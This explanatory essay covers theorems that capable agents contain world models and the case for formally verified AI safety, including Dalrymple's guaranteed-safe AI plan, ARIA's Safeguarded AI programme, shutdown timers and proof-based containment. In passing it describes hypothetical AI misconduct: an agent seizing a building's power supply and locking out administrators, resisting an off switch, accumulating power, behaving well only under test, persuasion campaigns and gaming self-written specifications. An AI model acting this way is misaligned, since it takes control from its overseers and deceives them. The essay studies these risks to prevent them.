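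A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because choosing a far less likely side would exceed its failure rate. The goal has depth 51, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt. In general, the error of the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and n = 51, the bound is 0.10 if δ = 0 and 0.14 if δ = 0.5. The bound is loose here, because the binomial probabilities show that an optimal agent first chooses A at k = 12 or 13, which puts the estimate within 0.02 of the truth. An agent with δ = 0.5 first chooses A between k = 11 and k = 14, and the error is at most 0.06.

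The bound is less useful for rare events. If a command causes an outage once in 100 uses, the bound at δ = 0 allows an error of about 0.02, twice the outage's probability. An agent that treated the outage as impossible would still choose correctly on all of these either-or goals.

The method also needs many goals. With 20 states and five actions, testing 25 values of k for every transition takes 50,000 goals, and each must list every possible order of successes and failures, about 34 million sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that goals with only two sequences are enough. The agent chooses between r successes in a row, which have probability p<sup>r</sup>, and s failures in a row, which have probability (1 − p)<sup>s</sup>. If an optimal agent prefers ten successes to four failures, but three failures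 to ten successes, then p is between about 0.65 and 0.70.

### Immediate goals and the experiments

An agent that is competent only at immediate goals does not need a world model. Suppose a service is down and the goal is to have it running at the next step. The agent has two restart commands and always uses the first. If both work equally well, this choice is optimal whether they work 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. An observer cannot rule out that possibility, and so cannot infer from the choice how often either command works. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal at all immediate goals place no limits on any single transition probability.

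The researchers tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, using a simplified algorithm and goals like Cifuentes's two-sequence ones. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.032 as the maximum goal depth rose from 10 to 100. The error then barely changed up to depth 600, probably because the agents' own knowledge was no more accurate than that.

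Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method worked anyway, which suggests that low average failure may be enough. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version of the theorem for average failure rates. However, the agents were built to learn a model and plan with it. The results therefore show that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one, but not whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

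### What survives under a deadline

A goal of depth 51 has a limited number of sub-goals, but the run may be arbitrarily long because each "eventually" can take any number of steps. The proof relies on this lack of a step limit. Because every state is reachable, an agent that keeps trying returns to the state it needs with probability 1. No fixed amount of training guarantees a good policy for an unbounded "eventually", but the theorem concerns only what must be true of an agent that already has one.

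The argument still works with a deadline if the agent always has time for every attempt. Suppose a restart takes one step, and after a success the agent needs one more step to take the service down again. The 25 attempts then take at most 49 steps, so the argument holds for a deadline 50 steps after the first action.

With a deadline of 35 steps, the agent has time for at most 11 successes. "More than 11" is impossible however well the command works, so the agent has to choose "at most 11". The estimate of p then cannot exceed 11/25, or 0.44, even if p is 0.9. With a deadline of 20 steps, no policy can make all the attempts, so every policy does as well as the best one and the agent's choices give no information about p.

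When a task has a time limit, the method is reliable only for transitions the agent can try often enough within one run. If the agent can reach a state only about once every 1,000 steps, it needs about 25,000 steps to make 25 attempts from that state.

When an agent learns from discounted rewards by Q-learning, each value it stores for a state, an action and a goal is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Each goal therefore gives one linear equation for those probabilities. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that with as many goals as states, exact values determine the probabilities for almost every choice of rewards. The goals can be single-step, but recovering the probabilities this way requires the agent's stored values, not just its choices.

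Experiments by Letcher and colleagues also provide evidence about agents trained without a model. One agent was trained to move a simulated two-jointed arm to just four positions, and the researchers extracted an accurate model of the arm's movements from the agent's value estimates. Policies trained only inside that model performed almost optimally on new goals, including reaching a given velocity. The arm's dynamics are deterministic, which makes them easier to recover.

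### How much the goals demand of the agent

Cifuentes points out that the either-or goals demand little skill. After its first action, an agent can move at random and still do as well as under any other policy, because it eventually makes all the attempts and there is no penalty for being slow. It only needs to work out which side is more likely, so its success is evidence that it can judge transition probabilities, but not that it can navigate. Cifuentes suggests that a time penalty could make the theorem false. A penalty would require the agent to move efficiently, but its first choice would then depend on travel times as well as on p, as with the 35-step deadline.

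The bound of 0.14 at δ = 0.5 also holds only if the agent does not randomise. An agent that tosses a coin to pick its first action, and then makes all the attempts, satisfies the either-or goal exactly half the time. Even the best policy cannot succeed with probability above 1, so this agent's failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5, although it has no information about p. Cifuentes proves a weaker bound that allows randomising but requires δ below 0.5. For p = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0.4, the permitted error is 0.28.

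His version also covers agents that see only part of the state, but the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent may satisfy a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Nayebi shows that simple bets on future observations reveal only which outcome is more likely, not by how much. To recover the probabilities, the observer can ask the agent to choose between betting on an observation and entering a lottery with known odds. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, use resets to probe the agent repeatedly from approximately the same situation.

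### Knowing only parts of the environment

The theorem assumes one failure rate for all goals up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unrealistic for deep goals. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a non-optimal policy that ignores history and does not randomise has a failure rate above δ on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can multiply over a sequence of sub-goals. An agent that does 99 percent as well as the best policy on each of 51 independent sub-goals does about 60 percent as well on the whole sequence, and with 500 sub-goals it does less than 1 percent as well.

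Lu and colleagues therefore look for individual transitions that the agent has mastered. They ask it to choose between *exactly* r successes and *exactly* r + 1 successes in N attempts. An optimal agent prefers r + 1 when p is above (r + 1)/(N + 1), so each choice compares p with a known number. For transitions that pass a check, which they call certification, the error is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

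The table compares the two bounds for p = 0.5 and 25 attempts.

| Failure rate δ | Bound of Richens and colleagues | Bound of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

The new bound is better for very competent agents and useless for incompetent ones. Its second term does not depend on how many attempts the agent makes.

Certification checks whether the true p lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so whoever runs it must already know p or have a good estimate. It can show which parts of an environment an agent understands, but people cannot use it to learn how an unfamiliar environment works. The check also removes many of the transitions with large errors, which partly explains the low errors among certified transitions in the experiments.

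Certification helped predict where an agent would succeed in a maze with 625 states. When Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took nearly optimal routes to them, but when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops.

They also prove that fitting a model to behaviour can give the wrong answer if the agent is less competent than the observer assumes. For example, an agent that always bets on few successful restarts looks competent if restarts rarely work, but is making mistakes if they usually work. Richens and colleagues note that their algorithm can also recover an agent's beliefs, right or wrong, assuming the agent acts competently according to its own model. The observer therefore needs independent evidence of competence to know whether the result describes the environment or only the agent's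 beliefs.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes what the agent does when someone gives it a goal. It does not show that the agent wants any of the goals. An agent that can take the service down 25 times on request may have no tendency to do so otherwise.

The theorem also does not show that the agent stores its model in a readable form or plans with it. In the environment with 20 states, the policy could contain a table of correct first actions for all 50,000 either-or goals. The algorithm would recover the transition probabilities from this table, even though none of its entries is a probability. Richens and colleagues hope that extracted models could supply the predictions that several AI safety proposals need, but say that future work has to make the extraction scalable.

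Nayebi points out that even perfect transition probabilities are not enough to answer some questions about individual runs. Suppose two restart commands each work half the time, and the first has just failed. The second might always work when the first fails, or it might never work then, and both possibilities fit the same probabilities. We therefore cannot tell from the probabilities whether a different command would have prevented a particular outage.

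Finally, the theorem does not guarantee good behaviour on goals outside its class. Any run that satisfies a goal in the class does so within a finite number of steps, so the class cannot express the outage clause, G(o → F r), over an endless run. The class does include the migration goal, F m, but that goal does not mention backups. An agent with a failure rate of zero could therefore finish every migration the company requests and delete the old tables without a backup each time. With an accurate world model, it could predict the data loss, but the goal does not require it to prevent that loss.

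## Whether formal specifications could make advanced AI safe

A company whose agent finishes a migration but loses the old data can correct the specification before the next migration. But if an AI system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, its developers may have no chance to correct the specification afterward. Some researchers therefore want developers to prove, before deployment, that such a system meets a formal safety specification.

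### The argument for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the case for this approach. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their argument needs four premises:

1. People can build a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, that is accurate enough for the purpose.
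2. They can write a safety specification in terms of this model and check that it says what they mean.
3. A *verifier* can prove that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.
4. Developers deploy the system that the proof is about, in conditions that the model covers.

If all four hold, nobody needs to understand how the AI works inside. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone could justify the same confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, which became safer because theory improved. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate later fell to under 0.4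 percent per decade.

Dalrymple published a more specific plan in 2023. In it, a very capable AI works inside an isolated computer, where it searches for a policy and for a proof that the policy satisfies a temporal-logic specification. A small, separately verified program checks the proof. Only the policy leaves the computer, and only if the program accepts the proof. People have to check the model and the specification, which Dalrymple expects to be far simpler than the policy. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, based its Safeguarded AI programme on this idea. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Nora Ammann now runs it.

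### Bounded tasks and the shutdown timer

Dalrymple's specification would rule out catastrophes and add a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than try to cover everything people value. He wants these tasks to have an end and a standard that the AI can fully meet, because an AI that can always do better has a reason to keep gathering power.

Suppose an ordinary plan gives the migrating agent a 0.98 probability of satisfying its specification. The agent could raise this to 0.99 by taking over the building's power supply and locking out the administrators. An agent that maximises the probability would do so. If the company instead asks for a probability of at least 0.98, the agent gains nothing from the takeover. Dalrymple also uses 0.98 as an example of a reasonable cap.

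The cap removes the reason for a takeover but does not forbid one, so Dalrymple would also penalise plans that make the world diverge from how it would have gone without powerful AI. But an agent could reduce this divergence by forcing people to behave as predicted. To prevent this, he would leave human behaviour largely unspecified in the world model. The agent then cannot rely on any prediction about people, and the best way to limit the worst-case divergence should be to leave them alone.

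Nothing that happens after the shutdown timer expires affects the policy's score. Unlike an off switch, the timer gives the agent no reason to resist being stopped, and any power the agent acquires can improve its score only before the timer expires. People can change the specification between runs.

But an agent whose goal doesn't depend on what happens after the timer ends also has no reason to avoid harm that arrives later, such as a deletion scheduled for midnight. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the safety specification. If the specification forbids data loss in the following year, though, the agent has a reason to leave something running to guard the data for that year, and the timer should prevent that kind of lasting influence. Requirements on the state at shutdown, such as the earlier clause about pending jobs, seem safer.

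### Modelling the world

A common objection is that the real world is too complicated to model. Even the migrating agent's servers have more states than anyone could list, and a model of a powerful system would also have to include its effects on markets and people. One critic of Dalrymple's plan doubted that checking a policy against such a model was feasible even in principle. Treating many similar states as one makes the check possible, but the result depends on how good the simplification is.

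Dalrymple replied that a simplified model can still give reliable bounds if it uses ranges of probabilities. Suppose that one simplified state covers many server conditions, and that a restart works with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, depending on the details. The verifier assumes the worst value at every attempt, so three attempts succeed with a probability of at least

1 − 0.15<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.997.

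If the range is 0.5 to 0.95, the guarantee for three attempts is only 0.875. This bound is also correct, but a company that requires 0.98 would not deploy the policy. As long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges, a crude model makes the method useless rather than dangerous. Dalrymple agreed that existing methods will not scale and called the modelling framework the hard part.

Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that the model contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check all of them without assigning probabilities. Synthesis treats the environment in the same way, and in both cases many sensible specifications become unrealizable. For example, if the model lets a reader react to any message in any way, no chatbot can guarantee that its messages will do no harm.

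Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could only threaten humanity if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. So where the danger is real, such a model must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a model good enough for one plan to work may not cover every relevant way a plan could go wrong, as a guarantee requires. The dangerous system's model also doesn't have to be interpretable, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

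Their more general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them. It also allows a rough calculation of how much an imperfect model matters. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification over n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

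Suppose that ε is one in 10,000 and the agent takes one step a minute. The guarantee is about 90 percent for 1,000 steps, or 17 hours, but 37 percent for 10,000 steps, or a week. This is another argument for a shutdown timer, because without one the guarantee eventually falls to almost nothing. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, and it has to hold for the policy that the search finds. A model that is right about ordinary migrations may be wrong about an unusual plan that looks good only because of an error in the model.

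### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to formalise. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on almost any fact about that person's life. A developer could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Measurable proxies for harm tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them.

One suggestion is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means for a car's camera software to recognise every pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to state. Another is to use conditions that are stricter than necessary, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. A third is to let a neural network decide when a concept like "harm" applies, but this brings back the problem of unreliable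 labels.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's thesis of May 2026, mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system had done nothing. The migrating agent, for example, might be allowed to raise the probability of an outage by at most 0.1 percentage points. The company then doesn't blame the agent for outages that would have happened anyway. Such a specification settles how to compare outcomes, but the company still has to say which outcomes are harmful.

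Dalrymple hopes to avoid much of the difficulty by describing catastrophes in physical terms. A critic raised a case where this seems impossible, in which an AI floods the world with persuasive arguments until people can no longer think clearly. The specification would apparently need a theory of human values or of sound reasoning to tell harmful persuasion from good argument. Dalrymple answered that the powerful AI in his plan argues only about whether a policy meets the specification, and that people settle questions of value earlier, when they draft the specification. He expects the penalty for divergence to rule out policies that spread propaganda. The plan doesn't define divergence, and the critic asked how he would define it, given that almost any useful action changes the future in countless small ways.

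A time limit makes some of these questions easier. Another critic imagined self-replicating machines that take the world apart, record it in detail and use the recordings in a vast computation. Whether this is a catastrophe might depend on the computation's moral value, so a permanent ban on such machines could rule out a very good future, while allowing them could lead to a terrible one. A specification that applies only for a limited period can ban all of them without losing much. The critic thought such a temporary specification was "tricky" but perhaps feasible.

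### From the proof to the deployed system

A proof about a design does not rule out errors in the program that implements it. Hillel Wayne, who teaches the specification language TLA+, makes this point about software in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026). He calls it nonsense to think that formal methods will solve the problems of AI-written code once and for all. Dalrymple and colleagues add that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

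They would respond by extending the proofs to the hardware, so that sensors, memory and processors are each proved to meet their own specifications. For cases the model doesn't cover, they recommend monitoring. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the conditions assumed in the proof still hold. If any don't, a backup system takes over with a smaller set of safety requirements. This works only if the car's sensors can detect the problem and the backup has time to act.

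There is some evidence that guarantees proved in a model can hold in practice. Ammann points to HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, such as the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Those components had narrow specifications, so their success is weak evidence about what a specification for a powerful AI could guarantee. Ammann also notes that a regulator who receives a proof needs a reason to believe that it is about the system the company actually runs.

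### If limited tasks are not enough

Even a perfect guarantee would not protect people from systems that lack one. Another company might deploy an unrestricted system first, perhaps because limited tasks earn less. Dalrymple's plan therefore also needs international agreement, limits on the computing power available for training, and monitoring to enforce them. The plan would not prevent dangerous capabilities from being developed, because he expected even the limited tasks to require them.

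He intended limited tasks to give people time for the harder work of deciding what they want from AI in the long run, and he did not claim that such tasks would solve the whole problem. In 2023 he estimated that his plan had about a 30 percent chance of working in time.

### Orthogonal's unlimited goal

Orthogonal, a research organisation founded in 2023, also wanted an entirely mathematical specification, but for the opposite purpose. It proposed to give a very powerful AI one complete goal to pursue indefinitely, without further human control. Its main candidate was QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", which, roughly, defines the goal through the answers a person would have given to certain questions.

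Orthogonal rejected goals that refer to concepts inside an AI, such as its idea of a happy person, because these concepts may change as the AI learns and modifies itself, while a mathematical definition stays the same. It aimed to find a goal that would lead to good actions if pursued with unlimited computing power, and then to build a real AI that approximates this well enough. Since such an AI keeps improving, Orthogonal wanted a goal that works from some point onwards, rather than one that works only until the AI becomes too capable.

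If the writer of a bounded specification forgets to mention a backup, the company may lose its data, but the run ends and someone can correct the formula. The specification also only has to separate acceptable runs from unacceptable ones over a limited period, and the writer can forbid too much when in doubt. An unbounded goal has to give the right result in situations that nobody has imagined, and the AI never reaches a point where it has done enough. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded goals because they want the AI to be able to satisfy the specification completely and then stop optimising.

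A drawback of bounded specifications is that people have to keep writing new ones and stay in control long enough to do so. Orthogonal expected that powerful AI would soon be beyond anyone's control, in which case a series of limited tasks would not help. It also expected its own plan to fail in most possible futures, perhaps in more than nine out of ten.

### ARIA's programme in late 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024. It aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that enforces such guarantees. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction.

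In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. The programme had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper. He now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof.

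ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes. According to its web page *Safeguarded AI*, that work was meant partly to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA considers that assumption refuted. The £59 million programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

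Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will instead focus on making society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its success would show that AI can help produce verified software at scale, but would no longer test the central claim from 2024, that people can specify and prove the safety of a powerful AI's effects on the world. According to the thesis, the benefit of using AI for this work still depends on how reliable and aligned the AI is, and whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030 is an open question.

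### What cheaper proofs can do

Proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents Claude's proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. A Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

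The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's task was to prove that no input up to a size limit causes a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope as 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

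This is close to an ideal case for the guaranteed-safety argument. "Crash" has a precise meaning, software could generate the specifications from existing tests, and people designed the processor that the model describes. But a library can satisfy every one of these specifications and still silently return the wrong customer's record. To rule that out, someone has to specify the correct result. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to a published technical standard. Engineers had already written down what that software should do, but no comparable standard exists for harm.

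Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services and benefits if customers believe this, but the evidence supports them. Vempaty and colleagues found that most verified programs on one benchmark had no statement about the result. They propose an automatic check that each program's postcondition refers to a definition in the accompanying specification, but point out that a definition that is true of every input would pass. Dalrymple sees proofs as a training signal for AI that is harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The same weakness limits this advantage, since a model that also writes the specification can write one that is easy to prove.

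Proofs that take little work can still help people find mistakes in a specification. Before using the migration formula, the company could use a prover to check whether the formula implies that every deletion comes at a later step than some backup. The prover would return the trace {b, d}, {m} as a counterexample. If each check takes almost no work, the company can run thousands, and it can have a language model suggest them. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly expect AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases that two versions treat differently. Mistakes that no check covers will remain.

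The clearest use for easily produced proofs may be in containing an AI rather than judging what it does. Dalrymple's first choice for a demonstration was a verified firewall, whose specification can list the connections it must block. If the firewall is proven to let the migrating agent reach only the two databases, it protects every other system in the company from the agent, even if someone has specified the migration badly. It does not protect the old tables, because the agent needs access to them to do its job.
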